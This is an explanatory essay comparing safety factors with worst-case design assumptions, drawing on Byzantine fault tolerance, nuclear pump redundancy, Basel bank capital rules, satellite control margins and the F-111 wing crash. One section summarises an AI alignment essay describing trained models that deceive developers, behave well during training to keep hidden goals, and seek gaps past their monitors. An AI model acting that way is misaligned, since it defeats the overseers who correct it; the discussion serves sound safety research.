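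A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes his order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If the commander orders an attack and Lieutenant 3 is a traitor, Lieutenants 1 and 2 each have two reports of "attack" and at most one of "retreat", so both attack. If the commander is the traitor, he might tell two lieutenants to attack and one to retreat. The lieutenants are then all loyal and report truthfully, so each has two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", and all three attack.

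In general, a system needs at least 3*f* + 1 computers to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so it needs four to tolerate one fault and seven to tolerate two. Six generals can't handle two traitors. If they could, three generals could each play the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the three could tolerate a traitor, which is impossible.

Lamport and his co-authors assume that the traitors can do anything but that the messengers are reliable. Every message arrives unaltered, the receiver knows who sent it, and a missing message can be detected. If the generals can also sign their messages with signatures nobody can forge, a solution exists for any number of generals and traitors, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order. But the designer then has to trust the signatures, which again depends on the cryptographer's estimate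 of what an attacker can compute.

### The worst distribution

A designer who wants to use probabilities can name a set of probability distributions that might be true and plan for the one that gives the worst result. This method would suit Hansson's example of material strength, where tests can't show which of two curves is right. An engineer could calculate the chance of collapse under both curves and design for the higher chance.

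The choice of distribution can make a large difference. If the yearly chance of a flood too big for a dam is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, then a country with 16,000 such dams can expect between 1.6 failures a year and one in about 600 years. Planning for the worst distribution means planning for 1.6 failures a year. But the designer chooses the set of distributions, and each one describes a quantity that somebody has already thought of. An engineer can try many distributions for the strength of a cable, for example, and still have no estimate of the chance that its fixing will come loose.

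### Causes that nobody has identified

A pump can stop for more reasons than anyone could list, but they all have the same effect on the cooling system, which gets no water from that pump. A design that can survive the loss of any one pump will survive every cause that stops only one pump, including causes that engineers discover years later. Likewise, the designers of the Glória funicular needed stronger brakes but did not need to foresee how the cable would break inside its fixing.

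Cause-independent and adversarial assumptions can protect against unknown failure modes because the designer lists effects, or allows any behaviour at all, without having to list causes. An adversarial assumption covers more failures, since a part can do worse than stop. For example, a sensor might report one temperature to one computer and a different temperature to another, and a design that allows only for lost sensors may not cope with that. The wider protection requires more hardware. Two computers would be enough to survive one fault if a faulty computer always fell silent, but the Byzantine case requires four.

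Assuming the largest credible event gives less protection of this kind, although the distinction is not sharp. An assumption covers more causes the closer it is to the harm. For example, assuming five metres of water around a building covers a tidal surge and a burst dam upstream as well as rain, while assuming a certain depth of rain covers only rain.

The spare strength in the Brooklyn Bridge's cables worked in much the same way, but only because the fraud cost less strength than Roebling had to spare. A designer who has removed a column altogether doesn't have to guess how much strength it has left. (Aircraft designers who assume that a new part already contains a crack are somewhere in between, since they still have to choose the crack's length.)

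The designer does have to guess how many parts will fail together. Suppose each of two pumps fails in 1 emergency out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 out of 10,000. If a shared cause, such as a flood or a maintenance error, also disables both in 1 emergency out of 1,000, the pair fails about eleven times as often, and almost all of the risk comes from the shared cause.

The single-failure criterion is weak against failures with a common cause. Although the official definition counts several failures from one occurrence as a single failure, the Atomic Energy Commission listed systematic, simultaneous failures of duplicate equipment among the matters it had not yet resolved. *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to the Advanced CANDU Reactor (ACR)* (Nie, Stretch and colleagues, 2006), a paper by engineers at Atomic Energy of Canada, describes the criterion as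 a way of dealing with random failures. Basic and Vrbanic name fire, flood and human intervention as threats to a system that meets the criterion.

The same problem affects the other examples. If each of four computers has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing during a flight, the chance that two or more fail is about 6 in a million, which may be acceptable. But if all four run the same program, one error in it can make them all fail.

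In buildings, the loss of one column can now affect a much larger floor area than when the rules were new. Arup notes that columns then typically stood on a grid of 6 by 6 metres, and that 12 by 13.5 metres is now common. An interior column on the larger grid supports about 162 square metres of each floor instead of 36. Arup therefore recommended a review of whether the loss of one member is still a suitable test. It describes the test as a standard measure of robustness that nobody claims is right for every building.

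In cryptography, the estimate most likely to be wrong is the attacker's computing power, because a large enough quantum computer would break several widely used encryption methods.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Atomic Energy Commission's successor, has begun to offer an alternative to the single-failure criterion. In 2005, its advisers said it was premature to choose one. In March 2026, the NRC completed Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. Applicants who use it must identify possible failures through a probabilistic risk assessment, some other systematic evaluation, or both. The law firm Perkins Coie describes this as a departure from bounding assessments and single-failure assumptions.

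A risk assessment can handle shared causes better, because analysts can estimate the probability of the flood that disables both pumps. It can also account for some unknown causes, since a failure rate from a long record of similar pumps includes unexplained stoppages. But the parts of a new kind of reactor may have no such record. Assuming that a part fails is most useful when there is no such record, and designers would probably be wrong to stop making that assumption just because the rules allow it.

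### Reasons for assuming the worst

So far the assumptions differ in what they cover. People also have different reasons for making them, and may argue at cross purposes as a result. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, sorts out the reasons that come up in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend:

- An opponent is searching for your weak points.
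- Most of the possible outcomes are bad, even though nobody is choosing among them with bad intent.
- A solution to the hardest version of a problem will also work for easier versions.
- Your effort will make the most difference if things are worse than you expect.
- Many individually unlikely things could go wrong, and they all have to go right.
- People's plans tend to be too optimistic.

Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris thanks for suggestions, proposed dividing such reasons between two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to concentrate on the cases where they do, whether or not you expect them.

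Shlegeris's example of the cryptographer belongs under the second question. A cryptographer designing a method of private communication assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message. The cryptographer knows this is usually false, but the assumption is simple, and a method that works under it will work in any milder situation. If no method works, the cryptographer has learned that privacy requires some other way of keeping eavesdroppers out. The objection that the assumption is unrealistic fails here, but it would be fair against a claim that most outcomes are bad, because that claim is about how often things happen.

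The argument about where effort makes the most difference has some simple mathematics behind it. Suppose the chance of success *p* follows an S-shaped logistic curve as progress catches up with the difficulty of the problem:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty)).

A little more progress then raises the chance of success at a rate of *p* × (1 − *p*). The rate is 0.25 when the chance is 50 percent but only about 0.01 when it is 1 percent or 99 percent, so the same work raises the chance about 25 times as much at 50 percent. Somebody who thinks success is likely should therefore work on cases that are worse than expected, and, as Shlegeris points out, somebody who thinks failure is likely should work on cases that are better than expected. The calculation leaves out how probable each case is and how many people are already working on it. It can help people choose projects, but it is a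 poor basis for deciding what a bridge or a reactor must survive.

The worry about many unlikely dangers doesn't fit neatly under either of Phuong's questions. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI system's training data and poisons it. He thinks this is unlikely, but that perhaps a hundred other scenarios are about as plausible. If each had an independent chance of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one happening would be about 10 percent, so together they deserve attention. However, working through a list of such scenarios protects only against the dangers on it.

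### A training process and a trained model

Shlegeris wrote his essay after noticing that he had made this kind of mistake. He had been confusing the process that trains an AI model with the model it produces.

Developers usually train a model by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its outputs score better. The procedure has no intentions, but it may produce a model with harmful goals. Such a model, unlike the procedure, may look for ways around whatever its developers do to stop it.

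Suppose training is equally likely to produce any of 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. If a new technique rules out nine of the dangerous ones, the chance of getting a dangerous model drops from 10 percent to 1 in 91, or about 1.1 percent. That is a large improvement, even though one dangerous model remains possible.

Suppose a dangerous model has already come out of training and has ten ways of getting past its monitors. If the developers block nine, they gain very little, because a capable model will find the tenth. At this stage the risk depends on whether any gap exists, whereas during training it depends on how common dangerous models are.

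So Shlegeris's first reason, that an opponent is at work, justifies a worst-case assumption about the trained model but not about the training process. People who expect training to go badly need his second reason, that most of the possible outcomes are bad. Shlegeris cites an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that more paths lead to a deceptive model than to a reliably well-behaved one. If they are right, pessimism is justified, but as an estimate that evidence could change. Shlegeris says that if half of the models training might find were safe, people would have a 50 percent chance of surviving. A developer who can't estimate the proportion could still plan for the worst plausible distribution.

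The separation is less clean in practice because a model can act before its training is finished. Shlegeris argues that a dangerous model can't interfere with training if training never produces it. But one that appears halfway through might behave well for the rest of training to keep its goals, and from then on the developers would be training a model that was working against them.

Shlegeris thinks designers facing an opponent should look for systems they can strongly argue are infallible. This seems possible only within stated limits. In the Byzantine generals problem, four generals can be certain of agreement if there is at most one traitor and nobody tampers with the messages, but three generals can't be certain even then. Developers who treat a model as an adversary likewise have to say what it cannot do, such as guess a password, alter its own monitoring records or coordinate with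 other copies of itself. These limits are estimates of the model's capabilities and can be wrong.

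## How a factor and a worst case are related mathematically

Like a worst-case assumption, a safety factor implies a limit on how bad things can get. A lift cable with a factor of 2 will hold any load up to twice the estimate, so its designer has in effect assumed a worst case of double the expected load. Some notation shows when the two methods agree.

### One rule written two ways

Let *d* stand for the design, such as the strength of the cable, and *u* for the conditions it meets, such as the load. Let *g*(*d*, *u*) measure how far the conditions exceed what the design can bear, so that the design is safe when

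*g*(*d*, *u*) ≤ 0.

For the cable, *g* is the load minus the strength. A cable that can hold 40,000 pounds has a *g* of −20,000 under a load of 20,000 pounds. Under 50,000 pounds its *g* is +10,000, and it breaks.

A designer with a best estimate *û* and a factor *k* checks a single point, *g*(*d*, *k* × *û*) ≤ 0. A designer who works from a worst case checks that *g*(*d*, *u*) ≤ 0 for every *u* in some set. Suppose the set is every load from zero to *k* × *û*. If *g* never falls as the load rises, it reaches its highest value at *k* × *û*, the point the first designer checked, so both checks accept the same cables. A worst-case limit can also be converted to a factor. If the estimated load is 20,000 pounds, requiring the cable to survive any load up to 50,000 pounds is the same as using a factor of 2.5.

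Codes with several multipliers work the same way. The office floor described earlier holds under any combination of a weight up to 1.2 times its estimate, a changeable load up to 1.6 times its estimate, and a strength as low as 90 percent of the calculated value. The engineer checks only the combination where all three are at their worst.

The equivalence fails when harm doesn't always increase with the load. Suppose a lift has a 4,000-pound counterweight and a 3,000-pound car, and the brake has to hold the difference while the car waits at a floor. With 1,200 pounds of passengers, the car is 200 pounds heavier than the counterweight. A factor of 1.5 raises the passenger load to 1,800 pounds and the difference to 800, so a designer who checks only that load will fit a brake that holds 800 pounds. But when everyone gets out, the counterweight is 1,000 pounds heavier than the car, so the brake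 slips and the car shoots upwards. Checking every load from zero to 1,800 pounds would have revealed the problem. A factor of 1.67 would also have produced a strong enough brake, but only by chance, because that calculation doesn't consider the empty car either.

### A failure mode missing from the analysis

Let *h*(*d*, *u*) describe a second way to fail, which the designers have not identified. The lift is safe only if both *g* and *h* are zero or less, but the designers check only *g*. A larger *k* makes them choose a larger *d*, and whether that helps depends on how *h* changes as *d* increases.

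Suppose the cable's fixing can bear only half as much as the cable itself. Then *h* is the load minus half the strength. With a load of 20,000 pounds and a strength of *k* × 20,000,

*h* = 20,000 − *k* × 10,000,

which is zero or less once *k* reaches 2. A designer who chose a factor of 5 for other reasons is safe without knowing about the weak fixing. For a fire in the car, *h* doesn't contain *d*, so raising *k* does nothing.

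A larger *k* can make *h* worse. When a rope bends over a wheel, the strain in each wire is roughly the wire's thickness divided by the wheel's diameter. An engineer who doubles a rope's strength by scaling up the same construction makes every wire about 41 percent thicker. This raises the bending strain on the same wheel by the same proportion, but halves the steady pull on each square inch of steel. Whether the stronger rope lasts longer or wears out sooner depends on which kind of stress does the damage, and a designer who never considered bending can't predict that.

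Dividing the cable's strength by a finite factor never reduces it to zero, so no such factor is equivalent to assuming that the cable has already broken. But that assumption leaves every other part at its estimated strength, whereas a factor applied throughout the structure allows for a limited loss of strength in every part.

### The Basel multiplier

Sometimes a factor can be calculated from a worst case. Bank regulation provides an example, although the calculation came after the rule.

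In the 1990s the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, let banks use their own computer models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. (Capital is, broadly, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before anyone else's.) Each model calculated value-at-risk, the loss that the bank should exceed only 1 time in 100 over ten trading days. The committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) set the capital requirement at three times the average value-at-risk of the previous 60 business days, or at the previous day's value-at-risk if that was higher. A bank whose value-at-risk averaged $10 million would normally need $30 million.

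Many banks thought the factor was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no factor at all. The Basel Committee answered with a list of weaknesses in the models:

- Large price movements are more common than the usual statistical curves imply.
- The past is not always a good guide, since markets can change abruptly.
- The figures describe positions at the end of the day and ignore trading during it.
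- Models cannot adequately capture exceptional events.
- Many models use simplified methods to value complicated holdings such as options.

The Committee judged 3 to be appropriate and reasonable, but its overview does not derive the number. According to *The Cost of Conservatism* (Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries, 1998), people had seen it as a somewhat arbitrary political compromise until Stahl offered a theoretical justification in *Three cheers* (1997). The toxicologists' factor of 100 was also explained only after it had been chosen.

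Stahl's argument concerns the first weakness on the list, which is that many models assumed gains and losses follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Let the average be zero, and let σ be the standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around the average. Under a normal distribution, losses exceed 2.33σ only 1 percent of the time, so value-at-risk is 2.33σ.

Now suppose the bank knows σ but not the shape of the curve. Chebyshev's inequality, a nineteenth-century theorem, holds for every distribution with a finite standard deviation. The chance of a result at least *m* standard deviations from the average, in either direction, is at most 1 ÷ *m*². If the distribution is symmetrical, no more than half of that chance is on the side of losses. Setting the half equal to 1 percent gives

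1 ÷ (2*m*²) = 0.01, so *m* = √50 ≈ 7.07.

The worst symmetrical distribution therefore requires 7.07σ where the normal one requires 2.33σ, and 7.07 ÷ 2.33 is about 3.

This factor comes from assuming the worst distribution, and its size depends on which distributions the regulator allows. *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications* (Mercadier and Strobel, 2021) covers two other sets of distributions. If the distribution need not be symmetric, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of a loss of *m* standard deviations to 1 ÷ (1 + *m*²). Setting that limit to 1 percent gives *m* = √99, or about 9.95. If the distribution may be lopsided but has only one peak, the limit is 4 ÷ (9 + 9*m*²), and *m* is about 6.59.

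| What the regulator assumes about losses | Standard deviations needed | Factor on the normal figure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 1 |
| One peak, any symmetry | 6.59 | 2.8 |
| Symmetrical, any number of peaks | 7.07 | 3.0 |
| Any shape | 9.95 | 4.3 |

Based on the one-peak result, Mercadier and Strobel suggest that a multiplier between 2 and 3 could be enough. They checked their limit against daily share prices for 1,748 companies over 42 years, and the measured value-at-risk never exceeded it in more than ten million comparisons. The check supports their assumption about the shape of the curve, but it can't show whether next year's standard deviation will be the same as last year's, because they took the value-at-risk and the standard deviation from the same period of past prices.

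The worst case without symmetry also roughly matches the results of anyone who sells insurance against a rare event. For example, a trading desk might gain about $100,000 in 99 periods out of 100 and lose $9.95 million in the other. Its average result is zero, its standard deviation is $1 million, and its loss is exactly at the 9.95σ limit.

The calculation leaves most of the Committee's list uncovered. If the true distribution is the worst symmetrical one, covering its shape takes the whole factor of 3. If the standard deviation also doubled, the bank would need about six times its reported value-at-risk. Stahl's second argument, also based on Chebyshev's inequality, concerned increases in the standard deviation that a model does not capture. A factor of 3 can cover a wrong shape or a tripled standard deviation, but not both.

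### The reward for a low estimate

Danielsson and colleagues argued that the factor was too crude, because Chebyshev's inequality is meant for cases where almost nothing is known about a distribution, and much is known about market prices. Extreme losses follow a common mathematical pattern, which analysts can fit to past data. Danielsson and colleagues report a test on 500 random portfolios of seven American shares over 1,000 days. Losses should have exceeded an accurate 99 percent value-at-risk about 10 times. On average, they exceeded the normal model's figure 16 times and the fitted model's 8 times. For a much rarer loss, which should have occurred 0.5 times, the averages were 3.55 for the normal model and 0.59 for the fitted model.

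Under the Basel rule, a bank that switched from the normal model to the more accurate one still had to multiply its value-at-risk by at least 3. If the switch raised its value-at-risk from $10 million to $15 million, its required capital rose from $30 million to $45 million. Danielsson and colleagues concluded that the rule might perversely encourage banks to underestimate their risk as much as possible.

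The Committee had tried to prevent this. Supervisors compared each model's predictions with the bank's actual results, which is called backtesting, and could raise the factor from 3 to as much as 4 if the model did badly. But the penalty was too small to remove the incentive. A bank that reported $10 million instead of $15 million and received the maximum penalty needed $40 million in capital, compared with $45 million if it had reported accurately. Even with the maximum penalty, any bank that understates its risk by more than a quarter needs less capital than if it had reported accurately, unless the supervisor withdraws permission to use the model. Danielsson and colleagues wanted a lower fixed factor and a wider range of penalties.

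Banks could also lower the figure without failing the backtest. Suppose a desk's only position will lose $100 million if a rare event happens, and the event has a 1 in 200 chance of happening over ten days. Most banks read value-at-risk off a list of past or simulated results, according to *The prudential regime for trading activities* (2010) by the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator. On such a list, the loss falls beyond the 1 percent cutoff, so value-at-risk is zero, and multiplying it by three still gives zero. Danielsson and Zhou (2017) found that banks can easily under-report value-at-risk on purpose without breaking the rules.

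Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of large losses when the standard deviation is known, but the Basel factor multiplied whatever figure the bank supplied. A derivation that assumes banks estimate their risk honestly can't justify the factor once they gain from making the estimate small.

### The losses of 2007–2009

The financial crisis tested the rule. Most banks' trading losses were significantly higher than their minimum capital for market risk, according to the Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009). Investment Executive, a Canadian financial newspaper, reported that an FSA study of ten major international banks operating in Britain found their investment banking operations had lost $240 billion, about 160 percent of the average capital they held against market and credit risk.

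The FSA partly blamed the use of a low multiple of value-at-risk for leaving banks with far too little capital. It reproduced 2007 figures for four banks, whose capital requirements for market risk ranged from 0.1 to 1.1 percent of their trading assets. At the bank with the lowest percentage, trading assets made up 57 percent of all assets, and a 0.1 percent fall in their value would have equalled the entire requirement.

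Danielsson and colleagues look right about the incentive but wrong, at least in hindsight, that a factor of 3 was unnecessarily conservative. They wanted the lower factor to go with better models, though, which would have produced higher estimates. It is hard to say whether any reasonable factor would have been enough, because the losses broke the assumptions behind the estimate being multiplied. The rules assumed that a bank could sell or hedge its holdings within ten days, but in the crisis buyers disappeared and banks had to keep losing positions for much longer. Models based on the previous one to five years also used data that contained nothing similar.

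In some cases banks didn't know what their assets were worth. The FSA describes a Bank of England comparison of how six large institutions valued the safest slices of certain packages of debt at the end of 2007. The highest and lowest valuations differed by more than the most capital a bank would have had to hold against those slices. The FSA noted that, in an extreme case, a bank could have covered its capital requirement by moving its valuation from the bottom of the range to the top.

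In July 2009 the Basel Committee added a worst-case assumption. Banks had to calculate a second, "stressed" value-at-risk for their current holdings, using market data from a year of significant losses, and hold capital against both figures. The new requirement was roughly

(3 × average value-at-risk) + (3 × average stressed value-at-risk).

A bank with averages of $10 million and $25 million would need $105 million instead of $30 million. The bad year enters the calculation regardless of how likely it is to recur. This also reduced a problem with the old rule, which lowered the requirement in calm markets and raised it in a crisis, when new capital was hardest to find. An early study of the whole 2009 package, which the FSA cites, estimated the average increase in market-risk capital at 224 percent or more.

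The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) criticised value-at-risk for encouraging banks to take on risks of rare, large losses. It proposed replacing the measure with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases. For a normal distribution, expected shortfall is 2.34σ, almost the same as the old value-at-risk figure of 2.33σ. But for the desk with a 1-in-200 chance of losing $100 million, value-at-risk was zero, while expected shortfall is about $20 million, because the loss makes up a fifth of the worst 2.5 percent of cases.

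The Basel Committee's current standard, *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, halves the earlier factor but assumes much worse conditions. Banks that use their own models must base expected shortfall on the 12 months in which their present portfolio would have lost the most, searching back to at least 2007. They multiply the result by 1.5, and backtesting can raise this factor by up to 0.5. For risks with too few real prices to support a model, the bank must supply a stress scenario, and if its supervisor doesn't accept one, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss.

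The incentive to underestimate risk is weaker but remains. The largest backtesting penalty raises the factor from 1.5 to 2, the same proportion as the earlier increase from 3 to 4, so a bank that understates its risk by more than a quarter could still face a lower capital requirement than if it had reported accurately, provided it kept its model. The threat of losing the model has changed more. The FSA had pointed out that withdrawing permission to use a model could raise a bank's requirement enough to threaten its solvency, which made supervisors reluctant to do it. The Basel Committee now grants permission desk by desk, and a desk that fails its tests moves to a standard formula while the others keep using their models.

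### Two small errors at once

The banks got into trouble largely because of a single bad number. A design can also fail when every number is nearly right, if the designer checked each one separately.

Control engineers face this problem in systems that correct themselves. A satellite's controller, for example, measures an unwanted rotation and applies a push against it. The strength of the response is called the gain. If a thruster pushes 10 percent harder than intended, the gain is 1.1 times its intended value. The gain margin is the range over which the gain can vary before the system becomes unstable, meaning that small wobbles grow instead of dying away. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) describes such margins as "safety factors" for the mismatch between an engineer's model and the real system.

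A standard example is a satellite that spins about one axis while a controller damps its rotation about the other two. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Multivariable Control* gives the algebra. Let *x* and *y* be the two unwanted rotations, and let *p* and *q* be the errors in the two gains, so that *p* = 0.1 means 10 percent too strong. With the spin that the example uses, the equations reduce to

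rate of change of *x* = −(1 + *p*)*x* − 10*p* × *y*

rate of change of *y* = 10*q* × *x* − (1 + *q*)*y*.

The spin mixes the two rotations. With no errors, the controller cancels the mixing exactly, so both cross terms vanish and each rotation dies away independently of the other. An error in one gain leaves some of the mixing uncancelled, and the factor of 10 makes the remainder large.

Wobbles die away as long as 2 + *p* + *q* is positive, which it always is while both gains are positive, and

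(1 + *p*)(1 + *q*) + 100*pq* > 0.

If only the first gain is wrong, *q* is zero and the condition becomes 1 + *p* > 0. The satellite would remain stable even if that gain were a hundred times too strong. The same is true of the second loop, so by the usual test each loop has an infinite gain margin against increases.

Now let the first gain be 10 percent too weak and the second 10 percent too strong. The first term is 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 and the second is −1, so the sum is −0.01 and the satellite is unstable. Each rotation now feeds the other slightly faster than the controller can damp them. For equal and opposite errors of size *e*, the condition is

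1 − 101*e*² > 0, so *e* < 1 ÷ √101 ≈ 0.0995,

or just under 10 percent. At exactly 10 percent the wobble grows by only about half a percent a second, but at 20 percent it doubles roughly every 0.7 seconds.

Raising both gains together wouldn't reveal the danger either. If *p* and *q* are equal, *pq* is positive and the condition holds however large they are. An engineer could multiply both gains by a common safety factor of 2, 5 or 50 and find nothing wrong because, as with the lift's counterweight, the dangerous point is not at the end of the range being tested.

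The remedy is to search over both errors together. Seiler and colleagues calculate that the satellite can tolerate independent errors in its two gains only while both gains stay between 0.905 and 1.105. If the two measurements of the satellite's motion can also be wrong, the range shrinks to between 0.941 and 1.051. The search covers any cause that changes these gains, such as a worn thruster or a badly calibrated sensor, but the engineer still has to decide how many quantities may be wrong at once.

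The satellite is an extreme case. For an aircraft controller, Seiler and colleagues find a safe range of 0.442 to 2.263 when the error is in one place and 0.648 to 1.544 when independent errors occur in three. The second range is much narrower but still leaves a useful margin. But errors of the size that upset the satellite are common. The textbook chapter describes an error of 20 percent as typical in the control of chemical processes.

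Seiler and colleagues also warn about computer-optimised designs. They construct a system that stays stable when its gain alone varies between 0.2 and 2.1, or when its timing alone shifts by up to 45 degrees of a cycle. A small error in both together, however, can make it unstable. Engineers who designed controllers by hand rarely produced such a system, because simple controllers had too few adjustable parts. An optimisation program can increase both standard margins while making the system more fragile to combined errors. The effect, though unintended, is much like that of a bank moving its losses beyond the 99th percentile, which improves the measured margin while reducing the real one.

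## How the F-111 crash replaced a factor of four with an assumed crack

The US Air Force judged the F-111 bomber by a safety factor until December 1969, when a crash led it to use a worst-case assumption instead. This is probably the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two methods, although the Air Force also changed its inspections and its choice of metals in the following years.

### The safe-life rule

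Metal can break under a load well below its strength if the load is repeated often enough. Each repetition lengthens a small crack until the remaining metal can't carry the load, a process called fatigue. Aircraft designers of the 1940s mostly ignored it. *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements* (Lincoln, 2000) reports that many early textbooks treated the designer's job as finished once the structure was strong enough. The Air Force accepted the B-47 jet bomber in 1950 after a static strength test. On 13 March 1958 two B-47s broke up in the air, one over Florida after 2,077 flight hours and one over Oklahoma after 2,418, and two more failed from fatigue within a month.

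Designers normally make aircraft strong enough to withstand 1.5 times the greatest expected load. Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish (2010), in *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety*, credit that factor with saving many aircraft from overload, but it does not guarantee that a structure will survive ordinary loads repeated thousands of times. The Air Force therefore also applied a safety factor to service life. Under its "safe life" rule, the manufacturer put a complete airframe through simulated flights in a laboratory and divided the hours it survived by a "scatter factor", usually four. A fighter meant to fly for 4,000 hours had to last 16,000 in the test.

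The factor was there because apparently identical aircraft wear out at different times, and the one in the laboratory might be unusually good. Engineers often describe such lifetimes with a Weibull distribution, whose shape number, *α*, is higher when the lifetimes are closer together. Impellizzeri, Siegel and McGinnis (1973), in *Evaluation of Structural Reliability Analysis Procedures as Applied to a Fighter Aircraft*, worked out the scatter factor *S* that gives a chance *R* that an aircraft in service will outlast its safe life:

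*S* = (*R* ÷ (1 − *R*))^(1/*α*).

The formula assumes that the test aircraft and the service aircraft come from the same distribution and fly under the same loads. If *S* is 1, *R* is one-half, because either aircraft is equally likely to last longer. If *R* is 99.95 percent, *R* ÷ (1 − *R*) is 1,999, and the factor depends heavily on the shape number.

| Shape number | Factor needed for 99.95 percent | Chance of early failure with a factor of 4 |
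|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 | 1 in 4,097 |
| 5.27 | 4.2 | 1 in 1,490 |
| 3 | 12.6 | 1 in 65 |
| 2 | 44.7 | 1 in 17 |

Impellizzeri and colleagues found a shape number of 5.27 in 1,060 tests of aluminium parts and structures, so four was a reasonable factor for an aluminium aircraft. The most heavily loaded parts of the F-111, however, were high-strength steel, for which Lincoln puts the shape number between 2 and 3, compared with 4 to 6 for aluminium. Lincoln's factors are much the same as those from the formula, at about 3.5 for a shape number of 6 and as much as 13 for a shape number of 3.

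### Sixteen thousand hours and one hundred hours

The F-111's wings swung backwards for fast flight. Each wing turned on a steel pivot fitting, and a steel box through the fuselage joined the two sides. Fatigue tests began in August 1968. The box broke after a few hundred hours because a bolt fractured, and in February 1969 it broke again at a hole for a bracket. In June a modified test article failed at 8,000 hours. The manufacturer corrected each fault, and a new box then reached 16,000 hours. The test loads were harsher than the Air Force expected in service, so it treated the result as 24,000 hours of normal flying and divided by the safety factor of four to get a safe life of 6,000 hours.

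These tests revealed weaknesses in the design that every F-111 would have shared. But on 22 December 1969 an F-111 lost its left wing as it pulled up from a rocket-firing pass over the Nellis range in Nevada, and both crew members died. The aircraft had flown for about 100 hours. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016), in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*, put the load at about 3.5 g, or three and a half times the load in level flight, less than half of what the design allowed.

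Investigators found a flaw 23.4 millimetres long and 5.9 millimetres deep in the lower plate of the pivot fitting. Its surface had oxidised and lost carbon, as steel does at forging and heat-treatment temperatures, so the flaw had formed before the aircraft was built. Metallurgists thought the steel had cracked while cooling after its last forging. The crack grew only slightly in service before the plate snapped.

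The manufacturer had inspected the part with magnetic particles, ultrasound and X-rays. In the first method, a magnetic field draws iron particles to any break in the surface, but on this large and awkwardly shaped part the field was too weak to move them to the flaw. Ultrasound couldn't detect a crack at that angle to the surface. X-rays probably failed because the crack was tightly closed and also lay at the wrong angle for them. AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design*, a guide for Air Force engineers, lists a nearby reinforcing rib as another cause. All three inspections missed the flaw because of its position and angle, so they were not independent chances to find it.

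A larger scatter factor would hardly have helped. By the Air Force's reading, the test wing had lasted at least 230 times as long as the one that came off. With a shape number of 3, the formula gives any one aircraft a chance of about 1 in 12 million of failing that early. Even with a shape number of 2, the chance of one such failure among all 563 F-111s built is only about 1 percent. So ordinary variation alone probably doesn't explain the crash, and a factor large enough to cover it would have retired every F-111 after about 100 hours. More testing wouldn't have revealed the danger either. Tiffany and colleagues report that an F-111 test eventually ran to 40,000 hours, but no test of a sound wing could show how long a wing with a deep forging crack would last.

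### A crack in every new aircraft

After the crash, the Air Force assembled a scientific advisory board, which recommended an approach called damage tolerance. The Air Force wrote it into its standards between 1972 and 1975. Engineers now assume that a new aircraft is delivered with a crack at each critical location, rather than assuming that it is sound. At a bolt or rivet hole, the standard crack is 1.27 millimetres (0.05 inches) long at the corner of the hole. Away from holes, it is a surface crack 3.18 millimetres deep.

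The engineer then calculates how fast the expected loads will lengthen the crack and how long the crack can get before the part breaks. The crack must take at least two design lifetimes to reach that length if nobody will inspect the part, or at least two inspection intervals if inspectors can get at it. Suppose a fighter has a design life of 8,000 hours. In a part that nobody will inspect, the crack must take at least 16,000 hours to reach the breaking length. If the calculation gives only 10,000, the designer can thicken the part to lower the stress, choose a tougher metal, or have the part inspected every 5,000 hours.

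One assumed crack can stand in for many causes. A drill can leave a burr, a tear, a burn or a score mark, and a worker can drill a hole twice or in the wrong place. Forgings and castings have their own defects. A study of 12 Air Force fleets in the late 1960s, which Tiffany and colleagues cite, found that more than 56 percent of fatigue cracks had started at defects present from the beginning. The Air Force decided that nobody could predict and model every kind of defect, so it chose the 1.27-millimetre crack as a substitute for all those that might occur at a hole. The calculation uses the crack's size and position and the loads on it, but not its origin, so it covers causes that nobody has listed, as an assumed pump failure does.

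Engineers also expected the assumed crack to cover some later damage. They found it inconceivable that corrosion could start a crack and grow it to a dangerous size before a crack present since delivery reached that size. Tiffany and colleagues now want that belief re-examined where designers rely on treatments that slow the growth of cracks around holes. Such a treatment lengthens the calculated time to failure, which gives a corrosion crack more time to become dangerous first.

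Unlike the assumption that a pump has stopped, the assumed crack has a size, which a real crack can exceed. The F-111's flaw was 5.9 millimetres deep, nearly twice the depth assumed under the new rule. A designer following the rule would probably have chosen a tougher steel or lower stresses, and the wing might then have survived longer, but the rule didn't guarantee that. For some titanium castings on the later F-22 fighter, the largest probable flaw was much bigger than the standard one.

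### Breaking aircraft on the ground

The rule came too late for the F-111s already built. Their steel was so brittle that inspectors couldn't rely on finding every dangerous crack, so the Air Force tried to break the aircraft instead. Crews chilled each one to −40 °C and loaded it to its design limits, 7.33 g upwards and 2.4 g downwards. Tiffany, a member of the advisory board, had used the same method on steel fuel tanks for spacecraft.

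The test works because the size of crack that breaks a part depends on both the stress and the metal's toughness, which is its resistance to cracking. For a crack of a given shape,

critical size ∝ (toughness ÷ stress)².

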